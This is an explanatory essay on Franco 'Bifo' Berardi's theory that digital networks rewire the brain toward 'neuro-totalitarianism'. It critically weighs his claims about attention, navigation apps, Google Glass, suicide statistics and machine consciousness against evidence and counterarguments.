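# Franco "Bifo" Berardi on neuroplasticity, neuro-totalitarianism and the rewiring of the brain

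## Who Berardi is and where the argument came from

Franco "Bifo" Berardi (born in Bologna in 1949) is an Italian philosopher, media theorist and activist. In the mid-2010s he argued that digital networks are changing the human brain. He reasoned that the brain adapts to its surroundings, which are now a stream of messages that runs by the network's rules, so people who live in that stream come to think by those rules too. He feared this would end in what he called neuro-totalitarianism. He also thought that a brain able to change in this way could change in other ways, and what hope he had rested on that possibility.

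Berardi came to the subject from radical politics and radio. In 1975 he founded the magazine *A/traverso*, and soon afterwards helped start Radio Alice, a pirate station in Bologna. He was a prominent figure in Autonomia, a 1970s movement of the Italian left that organised outside parties and unions. Like others in the movement, he fled to Paris, where he worked with the French psychoanalyst and philosopher Félix Guattari. He later taught the social history of media at the Brera academy in Milan, according to the author's note in his *Synthetic Colours*.

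Both settings led Berardi to ask how outside forces shape minds. Italian Marxists of the 1960s had studied "class composition", the way work, machines and language form a working class and its desires. Guattari rejected the view of the psyche as a closed system of inner relations. He held that a "machine", by which he meant anything that works and produces effects, comes from outside and changes the person it acts on. *And. Phenomenology of the End* (2014), Berardi's doctoral dissertation at Aalto University in Helsinki, joins the two schools under the name "compositionism". Since he already believed that outside machinery forms minds, it was natural for him to ask what the internet does to them.

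### An economy of signs

Berardi calls the present economy semiocapitalism, from the Greek word for sign. *The Neuroplastic Dilemma* (Berardi, 2014) explains that firms in this economy accumulate signs as assets. Words, images, code and prices are both the products and the tools of work. The raw material is mental activity: attention, memory, language and imagination. People still make and sell steel and shoes, but doing so now also depends on language.

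Berardi calls the people who do this mental work the general intellect, a term he took from a passage in Karl Marx's notebooks known as the "Fragment on Machines". Marx saw machines as knowledge in solid form, and he expected a society's shared knowledge to become a productive force in its own right. Less labour would then produce the same wealth, and people would have time for the arts and sciences. Berardi thinks Marx was right about the technology but underestimated the drive to accumulate, since working hours fell for some decades and then began to rise again. He adds that the general intellect has a body, which Marx's phrase leaves out. It consists of millions of people in front of screens, many of them on insecure contracts, who get tired and anxious. An employer who buys mental work cannot ignore a worker's loneliness or depression, as a factory that needed only his muscles could,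 because the nervous system does the work.

Berardi contrasts the metal worker on a classical assembly line with the mental worker. The metal worker had to move his muscles to the rhythm of the line, but his mind was "relatively free", so he could think about his children or a strike. The mental worker lacks this freedom. Her thinking is the process her employer wants to standardise, and she cannot turn it away from the flow of information, because that flow is the machine she works on. Someone answering customers from a script illustrates this, since the words are the product and she needs her attention to say them.

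Berardi cites no study of factories or offices for this, and the claim depends heavily on the word "relatively". Clerks also daydream, and a fast assembly line can leave workers little room for thought. The contrast is more convincing as an account of what employers now need to standardise than of what every worker experiences.

The infosphere surrounds all this work. It is the whole environment of signs and messages that reaches people's minds. Berardi takes from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan the idea that the technical form of messages shapes perception, whatever their content. His historical example is perspective drawing, which he thinks changed how people in the Renaissance saw ordinary space. The digital infosphere differs from earlier ones in its speed, its density and the kind of understanding it requires.

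### Conjunction and connection

Suppose a man needs to see a doctor. He tells the receptionist that it is probably nothing, but she hears his voice, sees how he is standing, and finds him an appointment that afternoon. The next time, he books online. He can only enter a date and choose symptoms from a list, so the form doesn't record his tone of voice.

The talk at the desk is an example of what Berardi calls conjunction, understanding between people that rests on bodies, context and empathy, with no code fixed in advance. The receptionist had to work out what mattered. The online booking, where somebody had already decided what would count as relevant, is an example of connection, interaction that works only if each party complies with a shared format or code. People and devices must therefore become compatible before they can exchange anything, and Berardi describes the growth of the web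 as the reduction of more and more things to a common standard.

His own illustration comes from *War and Peace*, where Prince Andrei objects to comparing war with chess. A knight is always stronger than a pawn, he says, but a battalion is sometimes stronger than a division and sometimes weaker than a company, and nobody can know which in advance.

Berardi treats the difference between conjunction and connection as a matter of degree. He writes that there is always some connection in a "conjunctive" body and some conjunction in a person formed by digital media. A text message between old friends, for example, has both. He also thinks connection began long before digital media. Following the philosopher Paolo Virno, he holds that language itself, with its conventional rules, began eroding direct empathy long ago, and that digital communication is the late stage of that process. But he sometimes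 makes a stronger claim. In the same dissertation, he describes the connective mode "swiftly" replacing a conjunctive mode that had prevailed since the Neolithic, and in *Engineering Self* (2016) he again writes of digital technology replacing conjunction with connection. The claim about degrees is easier to defend, but it makes his alarm harder to justify, because a shift toward connection need not eliminate conjunction.

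Berardi uses three further terms for the effects of connection once it is everywhere. A techno-linguistic automatism is a procedure built into digital communication that steers what people say and do without their consciously deciding. The list of symptoms on the booking form and a phone keyboard that suggests the next word are small examples. A swarm is a large number of individuals whose actions are coordinated by such procedures, with no central command. Berardi found the image in *Out of Control* (1992) by the American technology writer Kevin Kelly. Each animal in a swarm follows rules carried in its own nervous system. People get their rules from software, at least at first, and Berardi's larger claim depends on people internalizing them. Cognitive mutation is his name for the change that digital media cause in attention, memory, language and imagination. It does not require any change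 to the genes.

### How the brain came into it

Most of this argument was in place before Berardi wrote about neuroplasticity. In *Biopolitics and Connective Mutation*, Berardi (2005) described a passage from conjunction to connection and a mutation in the first generation to grow up with electronic screens. He proposed the word "cabling" for how power now works, by putting controlling devices inside the processes that form a mind. Michel Foucault, the French historian of prisons and clinics, had by contrast studied institutions that shape people from outside, such as the school and the factory.

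The evidence in that essay is mostly cultural. Berardi reads youth suicides in Japan, the Columbine school shooting and Gus Van Sant's film about it, *Elephant*, as symptoms of the same loss of empathy. He acknowledges that for judging changes in sensibility we have "no other instrument but ourselves, our antennae, our bodies", and that the observer may distort what he observes. He also complains that cognitive science, with exceptions such as the psychologist Ulric Neisser, treats the mind as a device with innate, unchangeable rules and so cannot recognise a mutation when one occurs. The essay does not explain how a stream of messages could alter the brain.

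Neuroplasticity is the nervous system's capacity to change its connections and activity in response to experience. Berardi pairs it with epigenesis, the unpredictable shaping of an organism by its environment, beyond what its genes fix. Biologists today mostly use "epigenetics" for chemical changes that affect how genes operate; Berardi's sense is older and looser. In "The Neuroplastic Dilemma", he writes that the genetic code is only a palette. Which of its possibilities become a living body depends on a long interaction with the environment, so in his view nobody can predict the outcome from the code.

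The artist Warren Neidich illustrates neuroplasticity with language learning in De Boever and Neidich's *The Psychopathologies of Cognitive Capitalism* (2013). A Japanese child who grows up in London learns English without an accent, and an English child in Tokyo learns Japanese just as well. Genes give children the ability to learn any of several thousand languages, and what they hear at home and in the street determines which one they learn. But as a child's hearing adapts to Japanese, the child loses the ability to distinguish the English "r". Experience closes some possibilities as it opens others, mostly early in life, during what developmental scientists call critical periods.

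That book came out of a conference that Berardi treated as a turning point. The California Institute of the Arts held "The Psychopathologies of Cognitive Capitalism" at the West Hollywood Library in Los Angeles on 10 and 11 November 2012. Neidich organised it with the literary scholar Arne De Boever and the writer Jason Smith. The speakers included the political theorist Jodi Dean, the media theorist Tiziana Terranova, who had co-translated Berardi's 2005 essay, and Bruce Wexler, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at Yale. Further conferences followed in Berlin and London, and the series grew into a three-volume anthology, according to *The Neural Battlefield of Cognitive Capitalism* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2021). In *The Mind's We*, an essay on the site Artbrain, Berardi wrote that he knew of no earlier meeting between European theory, with its interest in how societies form political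 subjects, and the Californian interest in technology and the ecology of mind.

Berardi took one remark from Wexler and repeated it for years: man is the animal who shapes the environment that shapes his brain. He added that this environment is now the infosphere. The remark suits him because it describes a loop. People built the network, so its effects on them are in some sense their own doing, even if nobody chose them.

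The French philosopher Catherine Malabou gave Berardi a reason to talk about brain tissue. In *The New Wounded* she argues that Freud founded psychoanalysis by separating psychology from neurology, and that this separation no longer makes sense when Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and trauma are such common forms of mental suffering. A few small ruptured blood vessels can change who someone is. Berardi extends her argument to young people who have lived among digital stimuli since early childhood. He suggests in the dissertation that overstimulation is also a trauma and calls for the same combination of psychology and neurology. The analogy is stretched, because Malabou's central cases involve damage that a neurologist can locate, whereas Berardi points only to a flow of information and a list of complaints that includes panic and trouble with attention. He also took from Malabou's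 earlier book, *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, the idea that plasticity is a political matter, since it can serve submission or emancipation.

Neidich contributed the idea of neuropower, a form of power that works on the brain's plasticity, above all during critical periods, to produce a compliant person later. He places it at the end of a sequence that begins with Foucault's disciplinary institutions. Neuropower targets working memory, what people hold in mind while they plan or choose, so it can influence decisions they have yet to make. Much of the chapter consists of proposals and open questions, such as whether marketers could learn to act directly on the brain regions involved in choice.

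Neidich also borrowed from Berardi, quoting his book *After the Future* (2011) on political domination that has become internal and indistinguishable from the machine. But Berardi blames panic and attention disorders chiefly on overload, while Neidich suggests they may be what remains when the normalisation of the brain has not fully succeeded. On that reading, a child's distraction is partly a sign of resistance, which would make the symptoms poor evidence that the network is succeeding in normalising the brain.

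### The main texts

The texts in which Berardi makes this argument overlap heavily. He reused whole passages, including the assembly-line contrast and Wexler's remark, so the agreement between the texts adds no independent support.

- 2013: "The Mind's We", Berardi's paper for the Los Angeles conference, which Archive Books of Berlin published in the volume that De Boever and Neidich edited.
- 2014: Berardi's *Neuro Totalitarianism* (2014), a 30-page pamphlet on the digital capture of attention, with Google as its main example. The press Semiotext(e) produced 28 pamphlets for that year's Whitney Biennial in New York, and the Whitney Museum's page *Semiotext(e)* lists Berardi among the authors who wrote new work on commission.
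- 2014: *And. Phenomenology of the End*, the dissertation and the fullest statement of the concepts. Semiotext(e) issued the trade edition, Berardi's *And* (2015), in November of the following year.
- December 2014: "The Neuroplastic Dilemma", in issue 60 of the art and theory journal *e-flux*. It is the most compact version, and the one that puts the choice between the two uses of plasticity most plainly.
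- December 2016: "Engineering Self", written for an e-flux project at the Istanbul Design Biennial. Here Berardi carries the argument over to data collection and virtual reality, and borrows another of Neidich's coinages, the "Statisticon", for a system that records what people do and feeds the patterns back to them as prescriptions.

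## How the network is said to remake the mind

Berardi's account of how the network changes people begins with a shortage of attention. People and machines can put unlimited material online, but people have limited time to attend to it because their bodies tire. He calls the online world cyberspace and the available attention cybertime. Marx thought that capitalism periodically produced too many goods, causing a crisis each time. Berardi argues that overproduction is constant in an economy of signs. Firms always offer more messages than people can take in, so they compete for people's limited attention.

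Berardi argues that the demand for people's attention also cuts into their sleep. He borrows figures from *24/7* (2013) by the art historian Jonathan Crary, who wrote that the average North American adult slept about six and a half hours a night, down from eight a generation earlier and ten in the early twentieth century. Berardi thinks the same pressure reduces the time people need to work through their feelings and make rational decisions, and he blames this for the brutality of much public life.

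### From attention to imagination

Berardi argues that phone messages first wear down people's ability to follow one thing at length. He says they then rely more on machines and less on their own memory, and what they do remember is mostly how to look things up. This affects imagination, which for Berardi recombines what a person remembers. For example, a schoolgirl writing a ghost story could draw on her grandmother's stories, which none of her classmates know. If she searches for ghost stories instead, she works from the same material as the rest of the class, and their stories come out alike.

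Berardi gives too little support for the step from memory to imagination. Readers at a public library share one collection but borrow different books, and the web holds far more ghost stories than any grandmother knew. People's imaginations would converge only if most of them chose the same few items, which depends on how search engines rank results and how many people look past the top ones. Berardi refers to Kalle Lasn, a founder of the magazine *Adbusters*, who had written about the automation of collective memory, but Lasn only makes the same claim in different words.

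Berardi's argument about critical judgement depends only on speed, so it could hold even if imagination stayed as varied as ever. Someone reading a written text takes in its statements one at a time and can stop to ask whether each is true. Electronic messages arrive faster and many at once, which leaves less time to ask this. Berardi concludes that myth is replacing criticism, as McLuhan predicted. He cites no experiment for this or any other step in his argument.

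### Words learned from a screen

Berardi also claims that a new generation is learning more words from machines than from mothers. He draws on the Italian feminist philosopher Luisa Muraro, who argued that a child accepts that a certain liquid is "water" because her mother told her so. The child first connects the word to the thing through trust in a particular person, with a voice and a body. Berardi thinks a child who gets her words from a screen learns them as conventions that happen to work, so they are less firmly tied to reality. He traces insecure employment to this change because he thinks workers whose language has lost its emotional roots find solidarity harder.

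Berardi gives no figures for how many words children learn from machines, and he mixes two changes that have different effects. He writes that mothers in Milan and London go out to work and leave their children with nannies from Manila or Nairobi and with screens. But a nanny also has a voice and a body, and a child can trust her about what "water" means. By Muraro's argument, then, only the hours with the screen could do the damage Berardi describes.

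### Why people comply

None of this forces anyone to use the network. Berardi argues that nearly everyone does because people who want to influence others must accept the format in which others communicate. A restaurant owner who refuses online listings can still cook and put a sign in the window, but visitors who choose from their phones will never learn that the place exists. Similarly, Berardi says, a dissident can think and speak freely but will not be heard outside the format. He believes this has broken the art of politics, because people have to accept the rules before they can act together to change them.

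This explains why people join, but it doesn't show that joining silences them. The restaurant owner can sign up and use her listing to complain about the listings company. Berardi published "The Neuroplastic Dilemma", which is hostile to digital networks, in an online journal. A format excludes what it can't carry, such as the tone of voice the receptionist heard at her desk. Political dissent can usually be put into words, which digital networks carry easily.

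### The suicide figures

Apart from Crary's figures on sleep, the numbers Berardi gives for harm are about suicide, which he attributes to stress, emotional impoverishment and the assault on attention. Citing a 2007 World Health Organization page, he writes that suicide rates rose by 60% worldwide in 45 years.

Those 45 years are probably 1950 to 1995, the period covered by a graph that the WHO put on its website in 1999, according to Bertolote and De Leo in *Global suicide mortality rates*. For that period, Bertolote and Fleischmann calculated a rise of about 49% for men and 33% for women in *Suicide and psychiatric diagnosis* (2002). They urged caution even about these figures, because the 1950 figure rested on 11 countries and the 1995 figure on 62, including former Soviet republics with very high rates that had only recently begun to report separately. *Suicide and mental disorders* says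 the 60% rise took place "in some countries". Whatever its true size, the increase came before most people had used the web.

Since then the global rate has fallen. WHO estimates in Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* show a 35% drop in the age-adjusted rate, from 13.6 to 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people. A separate study, reported in HealthDay's *1990 to 2021 Saw Global Decline in Mortality Rate for Suicide*, found a fall from 14.9 to 9.0 over those three decades, as the web spread around the world. The estimates are rough because WHO has to model the rates of 97 countries, where about 61% of suicides occur, according to its data page *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. The rate also rose 17% in the Americas between 2000 and 2021, according to The Star's *One in 100 deaths worldwide linked to suicide* (2025). Even so, these figures do not support the idea of a worldwide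 epidemic that grew with the network.

Berardi's other evidence comes from a visit to Seoul, where he noticed many people staring at their phones as they walked, and afterwards "discovered" that South Korea had the highest suicide rate in the world. It did not have the highest rate in 2019, when Lesotho's was 87.5 per 100,000 and Eswatini's 40.5, according to the WHO figures in Statista's *Global suicide rates*. South Korea does have the highest rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 24.8 against an average of 10.9 in 2023. But it has ranked first there since 2003, according to Park's *Korea Lives Longer but Is Unhappier* (2026), and smartphones became common only years later.

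Korea's suicide rate among teenagers rose from 8.0 to 8.6 in 2025, the highest on record, while the overall rate fell for the first time in three years. The rise among teenagers fits Berardi's fears. Seoul Shinmun's *Suicide Rate Falls for First Time in Three Years* (2026) lists social media and cyberbullying among the likely causes, along with pressure at school and psychological distress. The figures alone do not show how much of the rise is due to phones and how much to exams.

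### Getting lost

Berardi's case is more persuasive when he describes particular tools. Someone new to a city gets lost, passes a bakery and a tower with a broken clock, and next time knows to turn left at the bakery. After some months she has her own mental map of the city, full of places where something happened to her. Berardi calls this singularising a place, or making it one's own. He quotes Jorge Luis Borges, who after going blind still carried Buenos Aires in his head as footsteps, deaths and dreams.

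The Italian architect and anthropologist Franco La Cecla distinguished two meanings of orientation, the active ability to organise one's surroundings into a frame of reference and the passive ability to follow a map, a compass or a sign. La Cecla thought modern planners had already favoured the passive kind by building suburbs that people could cross on the way to work without feeling anything about them. Berardi sees satellite navigation as the end point of that development.

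Berardi explains how satellite navigation works. Each satellite continually transmits its position and the time. The receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite, which places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around it. With several satellites, the receiver must be where the spheres meet, and the phone shows that point on a map. The walker does not need to look at the street for any of this to work. Berardi therefore predicts a "rapid atrophy" of the sense of orientation, perhaps within a generation, as people stop making inner maps.

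People used paper maps for centuries and still got to know their cities, so following directions cannot by itself destroy the active ability to find one's way. But people using a paper map have to match the drawing to the streets in front of them and notice when they have gone wrong. Berardi's prediction is most plausible for spoken turn-by-turn directions, which do this work for the user. Researchers have since tested parts of the prediction, but Berardi did not wait for their results before stating as fact, in "Engineering Self", that Google Maps had fundamentally altered people's sense of space.

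### Google Glass at the Colosseum

In 2013, as Berardi was writing, Google was launching Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles, with a display near the eye. He imagines a visitor to Rome who stands in front of the Colosseum and clicks, and information about the building appears between her and it. Berardi assumes that this information is an average of what other users have uploaded, so every visitor has much the same "already experienced experience" of the Colosseum. If she then meets a stranger, Glass identifies him, and she acts on its suggestions before forming her own impression.

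A few lines earlier, however, Berardi complains that Google fits its answers to each user's past questions. If so, two visitors should see different things. He could reply with his distinction between individualism and singularity, on which consumers compete and choose as individuals but have highly standardised goals and tastes. Tailored answers might then sort visitors into a few types. Printed guidebooks had already given thousands of tourists the same account of the Colosseum without stopping them from arguing about it. Google Glass differs mainly in timing, because its commentary can arrive before the visitor has had a good look.

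Google withdrew the consumer version of Glass in 2015 because of its price, clumsy design and worries about privacy (Korn, 2023, *Google to stop selling Google Glass smart glasses, shifting focus to AR*). A workplace version followed in 2017, and Road to VR's *Google Discontinues Glass Enterprise Edition Smartglasses* reports that its sales ended on 15 March 2023. X, which developed Glass, reports in its own history, *Google Glass*, that the device had helped workers at companies such as General Electric finish tasks 34% faster. A worker who follows instructions on a display while her employer counts the minutes saved illustrates Berardi's theory better than a tourist wearing Glass does.

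Google has since returned to the idea. *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026) announced glasses with a camera and hands-free help from Gemini, Google's AI model. Rutherford (2026), who tried them, noted in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance* that they have no display, so a wearer at the Colosseum would hear about it without seeing anything on the lenses. Gemini composes its answers from patterns in text written by vast numbers of people, which is closer to Berardi's "average" than a page of search results was.

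The failure of Glass therefore does little to undermine the proposed mechanism, since a phone can provide it for anyone who reads about the Colosseum while standing in front of it. The failure counts more against Berardi's claim that resistance to new communication devices "would be futile" because they cut off anyone who refuses them. People refused Glass without being cut off. Refusing a device isolates people only after most others have adopted it, as they had with the phone, and buyers can still refuse it before then.

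### Three steps to neuro-totalitarianism

Berardi calls the result neuro-totalitarianism, by which he means a growing uniformity of thought, perception and behaviour that comes about as techno-linguistic automatisms take hold in communication and then in people's minds. He says this has nothing to do with the Fascist form of totalitarianism described by Giovanni Gentile, the philosopher of Italian Fascism, in which the regime subjected everything to the state, from the economy and the schools to moral conduct.

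The process begins with the permanent wiring of communication. Berardi gives the mobile phone more weight than the computer because people carry it everywhere. It keeps every speaker on the network at all hours and lets employers hire from a worldwide pool of insecure workers. In the next step, recorded, standardised stimulation replaces lived experience, as in his examples of navigation and Glass. The last step is direct intervention in the nervous system. Drugs already act on the chemicals that regulate mood and attention, and Berardi expects implants and devices that programme neurons. He also points to the brain-mapping project that US president Barack Obama announced in April 2013, although a map of the brain's activity does not yet provide a way to control it.

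Berardi says that the wiring and the standardised experience affect the mind's "software", and that only the drugs and implants are aimed at its "hardware". Taken literally, this contradicts his main claim, because if phones change only the software, media have not rewired anyone's brain. A few pages later, however, he lists Alzheimer's disease, autism, panic and attention disorders as signs of a disturbance that has already reached the hardware. He offers no evidence that media cause any of them.

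The division between software and hardware fits neuroplasticity poorly, because a computer can run a new program without any change to its chips, whereas a brain that learns something alters its own connections. Berardi quotes the social theorist Dimitris Papadopoulos, who wrote that brain matter is "simultaneously the actor and the result of its own activity", and agrees with him that thought is not a universal program running on fixed circuits. To be consistent, Berardi should drop the division. Habits formed on a phone would then count as changes in the brain, and implants would differ only in acting on it directly. But learning to knit also changes the brain, so the claim that media rewire it would be true but unremarkable. The alarming version of the claim needs evidence that these particular changes are large, harmful or hard to reverse.

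### When a prediction becomes a prescription

"Engineering Self" also describes what happens to the traces people leave. Foucault used Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison designed to keep inmates constantly visible, as a model of power. Berardi thinks social life has become too fast and complicated to control by watching alone. Computers now extract patterns from records of past behaviour, and companies apply those patterns to what people do next.

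Berardi describes how recording people's behaviour turns into prescribing it. Suppose a man plays sad songs for a week after his girlfriend leaves. His music service records this, predicts that he will want more, and lines them up. He lets them play, and the service counts that as confirmation. A month later it treats him as someone who likes sad songs, and by then he may be, partly because the service acted on its prediction. Berardi links this change to filter bubbles, the internet activist Eli Pariser's term for personalised selections that keep the rest out of sight. Berardi calls the result "engendered determinism", since the system helps to produce the predictability it relies on.

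The loop makes the man resemble his past self. This differs from the danger Berardi worried about at the Colosseum, that everyone would become alike, because a society in which each person repeats himself could still be varied. The loop would make everyone alike only if the service sorted people into a few types and steered each listener towards the average for his type, which depends on how a company designs its system.

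The same essay considers virtual reality, where a user moves through a world that someone else has imagined, which looks like the clearest case of standardised experience. Berardi expects people to retreat into such worlds as their cities decay, but he also suggests that these worlds may contain "lines of escape", because a curious traveller might wander off the automated path. He does not explain why curiosity should survive there if navigation and Glass destroy it in Rome.

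### Does the word fit?

Totalitarianism usually means a ruling party and terror, which Hannah Arendt considered its essence. The process Berardi describes has neither. Nobody arrests a restaurant owner who stays off the listings, and the companies that write the procedures compete with one another and share no doctrine.

The best case for the word "totalitarianism" starts from Gentile's definition, which concerns how much of life a power governs, whatever its methods. The party and the police were imperfect means of control because a frightened citizen could recite the slogans without believing them. If automatisms worked as Berardi says, people would lose the habits of thought they need to disbelieve. Demichelis (2024), in *Non sapere aude!*, likewise warns that neurotechnology could manipulate minds far more than twentieth-century totalitarian regimes did. Berardi also uses the word in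 a philosophical sense. Early in the dissertation, he calls a philosophy totalitarian if it gives every fragment a fixed place in a whole. A network that carried only compatible messages would do something similar to people.

One-way surveillance is another resemblance. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Brave new screens* (2018) quotes Meyrowitz, who fears the loss of privacy less than the loss of "the ability to monitor those who monitor us". But the essay also cites *The New Digital Age*, in which Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen expected the same technology to help shopkeepers in Addis Ababa or San Salvador document official corruption.

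These arguments justify the term "neuro-totalitarianism" for the end state Berardi fears, but it exaggerates the present. By his own account, people can still think and say what they like. A dissident who rejects the format loses an audience, whereas under a totalitarian regime she could have been killed. Neidich's "neuropower" would have been a better term, since it describes a power that works on the brain without implying that this power is already total.

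## The dilemma: one plastic brain, two possible projects

Neuro-totalitarianism is one of two things Berardi thinks people could make of a plastic brain. To explain the other, he turns to determinism in "The Neuroplastic Dilemma," defining it as the theory that a chain of causes accounts for every physical event. He believes the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, began from a version of this theory in which genes determine an organism as a code determines the meaning of a message. Once researchers had mapped the genome, many instead stressed epigenesis, the influence of surroundings, and Berardi concludes that determinism fails as a description of life.

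Berardi's argument refutes only the idea that genes settle everything. Two cuttings from one rosebush will grow differently in sun and in shade, but sun and shade are causes too, and a determinist could say that a gardener with enough information would have predicted the result. Berardi also mentions Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a result about particles, without connecting it to the growth of a body or a brain. The rest of his essay depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can predict a person's life from her genes.

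### A false theory that people make true

Berardi adds that determinism "is not only a description; it is also a project". Suppose a school buys software that marks essays, and the software rewards long sentences and the word "furthermore". This is a poor theory of good writing, but the pupils want good marks, and after two years they all write this way. They have made a false theory true by adapting to it. Berardi calls this kind of process cognitive automation, in which people insert automatic procedures into thought and leave less room for the unpredictable results of epigenesis.

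He thinks the same has happened to government. In his dissertation, Berardi describes trading programs that buy and sell shares thousands of times a second, while a parliament needs days or months to decide anything and years to carry it out. He uses "history" for changes on a scale that people can grasp and govern, and "evolution" for changes too large, small, fast or slow for that. He says finance has passed from history to evolution. Speed does make politics harder, but people can still govern a fast market through rules they write beforehand at their usual slow pace. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far.

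Berardi traces the project to the American Puritans, whose yes-or-no religion he compares with the zeros and ones of a computer. He contrasts them with the Catholics who used ambiguous images to convert Mexico. The comparison confuses two meanings of "binary", since zeros and ones can encode an ambiguous image as easily as a yes-or-no doctrine.

Berardi finds the project's ideology in transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the limits of the human body. His main example is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) proposes scanning a brain in detail and recreating the person on a computer. Kurzweil expected tiny robots in the brain's capillaries to make such scans possible in the 2020s. Berardi argues that the plan makes sense only if conscious behaviour results from a chain of causes that engineers could reproduce. He sees Google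 as the same project run as a business, because it captures people's attention and turns what they do into automatic sequences.

He supports this link with the mistaken claim that Kurzweil "is now the director of a program called Google Brain". Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) reports that Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012 as a director of engineering working on machine learning and language processing. But Google Brain was a separate research team that started in 2011, and Fortune (2016) names Jeff Dean as one of its co-founders and leaders. The error makes transhumanism look more central to Google than it was. A company can try to predict what people will click on without taking a view on whether minds can live in computers.

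### What a copy would lack

Berardi answers "yes and no" to the question of whether engineers can automate experience. Any part of thinking that follows a formal procedure can become an algorithm, so he accepts that a machine might one day behave just as a person does, but he denies that it would experience anything. Experience, he argues, takes place in time, and time matters to a conscious being because its body is wearing out and it knows that it will die. Because information doesn't age, he concludes, a machine made of it could have no sense of time passing and therefore no self. Berardi derives the word "experience" from the Latin *perire*, to perish, but it comes from *experiri*, to try.

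The idea of lived time comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who called it duration. In a calculation, past and future both follow from the present state of things, whereas in duration something new can appear. Berardi illustrates the difference with memory. A woman of fifty remembers a quarrel with her sister differently from the way she remembered it at twenty, because she has changed. Engineers might plant memories in an android, as in the film *Blade Runner*, but Berardi doubts that they could make memories that change as the android grows older.

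This argument has a political purpose. If a machine could reproduce everything in a person, digital networks might eventually absorb everything in her too. Berardi writes that "the game is over" but also that it "is continuously opening again." He believes that a living body always has something that information leaves out, so capitalism can never finish taking over mental life.

A functionalist would reply that Berardi assumes what he needs to prove. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out and pull away. On this view, a machine that kept track of time, revised its memories as it changed, foresaw its own end and tried to put it off might well be aware of death. Berardi would say the machine was only behaving as if it were aware, because he holds that the sense of duration is suffering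 and not behaviour. But the dispute is about whether anything could do all this without suffering, and he settles it by defining experience so that machines can't have it.

Berardi's use of the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doesn't help his argument. Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) partly to persuade readers that flexible intelligence could arise from inflexible rules. Berardi replies that a living creature meets "millions of situations", so building a machine as flexible as a creature is an infinite task. But millions is a finite number, and no creature prepares for each situation separately. Berardi also quotes Hofstadter as saying that a machine with discrete states cannot be expected to mimic the nervous system. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote that passage in 1950, when setting out an objection to thinking machines that he went on to answer.

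Small children are also a problem for the claim that experience requires awareness of death. A two-year-old who burns her hand on a stove has an experience, although she doesn't know she will die. Berardi could say that she feels time passing without understanding that it leads to death, but then awareness of death is no longer necessary, and he needs another reason to deny that machines have experiences.

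Functionalists haven't proved their case either. A computer can simulate a storm without making anyone wet, and perhaps it could simulate dread without feeling any. Berardi's politics doesn't depend on who is right. He only needs people to keep some experience that the network can't standardise, and they could do so even if machines had experiences too. This is still a thin hope, because keeping that experience wouldn't by itself free people from the network.

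### Adapting or recovering

Plasticity is "double-edged" for Berardi in the same way as determinism, since it describes the brain and also makes a strategy possible. People can adapt their nervous systems to an environment they find more and more intolerable, or use the same capacity to recover empathy and solidarity.

Berardi thinks the adaptation is already well under way. Suppose a man watches the news on his phone every night. The first pictures of drowned children keep him awake, but by winter he can look at them while he eats. Berardi calls this a moral anaesthesia, and he fears it could end in a "social lobotomy", in which drugs or surgery remove whatever in people still rebels against the economy. But the man may have stopped reacting because he can do nothing for the people in the pictures. If his neighbour fell on the stairs, he might run to help as fast as ever. Berardi infers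 a general loss of empathy from people's reactions to images, which are a poor guide to how they treat someone in front of them.

The other possibility is that people deliberately reshape their own brains. Berardi calls this conscious neuro-evolution and asks whether people could govern it, but he never answers. The question is hard for him to answer because he defines evolution as change that human will cannot control. He needs to show how people could regain control over such change, and he offers two ideas, disentanglement and chaosmosis.

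### Disentanglement and a new rhythm

Disentanglement means freeing knowledge and mental activity from the economic rules that now organise them. Berardi explains it with a thought experiment in which Europe's financial system collapses, governments stop paying wages and money loses its power over people. Engineers would still know how to build bridges, doctors how to treat the sick and poets how to write. In his terms, this knowledge is the content, and capitalism is only the form that holds it. He adds that the longer the form lasts, the more it damages the content, and gives the defunding of public schools as an example.

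The thought experiment shows that skills would survive the crash, but not that anyone could use them. The doctor needs someone to deliver insulin, and the engineer needs steel and some way of knowing which town most needs a bridge. People now coordinate much of this through money, often badly. Berardi wants other principles of production and exchange, but he doesn't say how people would use them to distribute supplies or decide what to build.

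Chaosmosis is the title of Guattari's last book. Chaos here means an infosphere that moves too fast for the brain to make sense of it. The mind reacts with a spasm, working harder and more painfully, like a cramped muscle. Chaosmosis is the way out of the spasm, a shift to a new rhythm that lets people make sense of their surroundings again. Guattari wanted therapy to help patients find a rhythm of their own. On this view, a therapist who only gets an exhausted programmer back to her desk has adapted her to what made her ill. Berardi assigns the work of chaosmosis to "art, education, and therapy", because he believes politics has broken down and can't do it.

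Berardi gives the example of people who start singing together simply because they like how their voices sound. They listen and adjust to one another without belonging to the same nation or party. He knows that fascists also build communities on shared rhythm, and says the danger comes when belonging is compulsory. But a song that people join freely can still serve a bad cause. To recognise when it does, they need political judgement, which Berardi has left out of his cure.

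### The occupations that never came

Berardi tried the idea himself in 2011, when he founded the European School for Social Imagination (SCEPSI) with a group of artists and activists. Its founding text was Berardi (2011), in *I Want to Think*. Protests had been spreading through European universities since October 2010, and he predicted that their influence would grow. He also said the European Union was heading for "total collapse". He wanted people who work with knowledge to create their own institutions, with poetry as the language of a shared therapy, rather than restore the old public university.

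SCEPSI held conferences in San Marino, Barcelona and Kassel. dOCUMENTA (13), the 2012 edition of Kassel's large art exhibition, lists a SCEPSI event with Berardi and the artist Hito Steyerl. Berardi had expected long university occupations, but they never came. "I was wrong," he writes. He had judged the students by the standards of 1968, when students spent their days studying, arguing and living together. Students now had jobs and came to the university to pass their exams and leave. The Occupy movement also faded, squeezed, in his view, between finance and nationalism.

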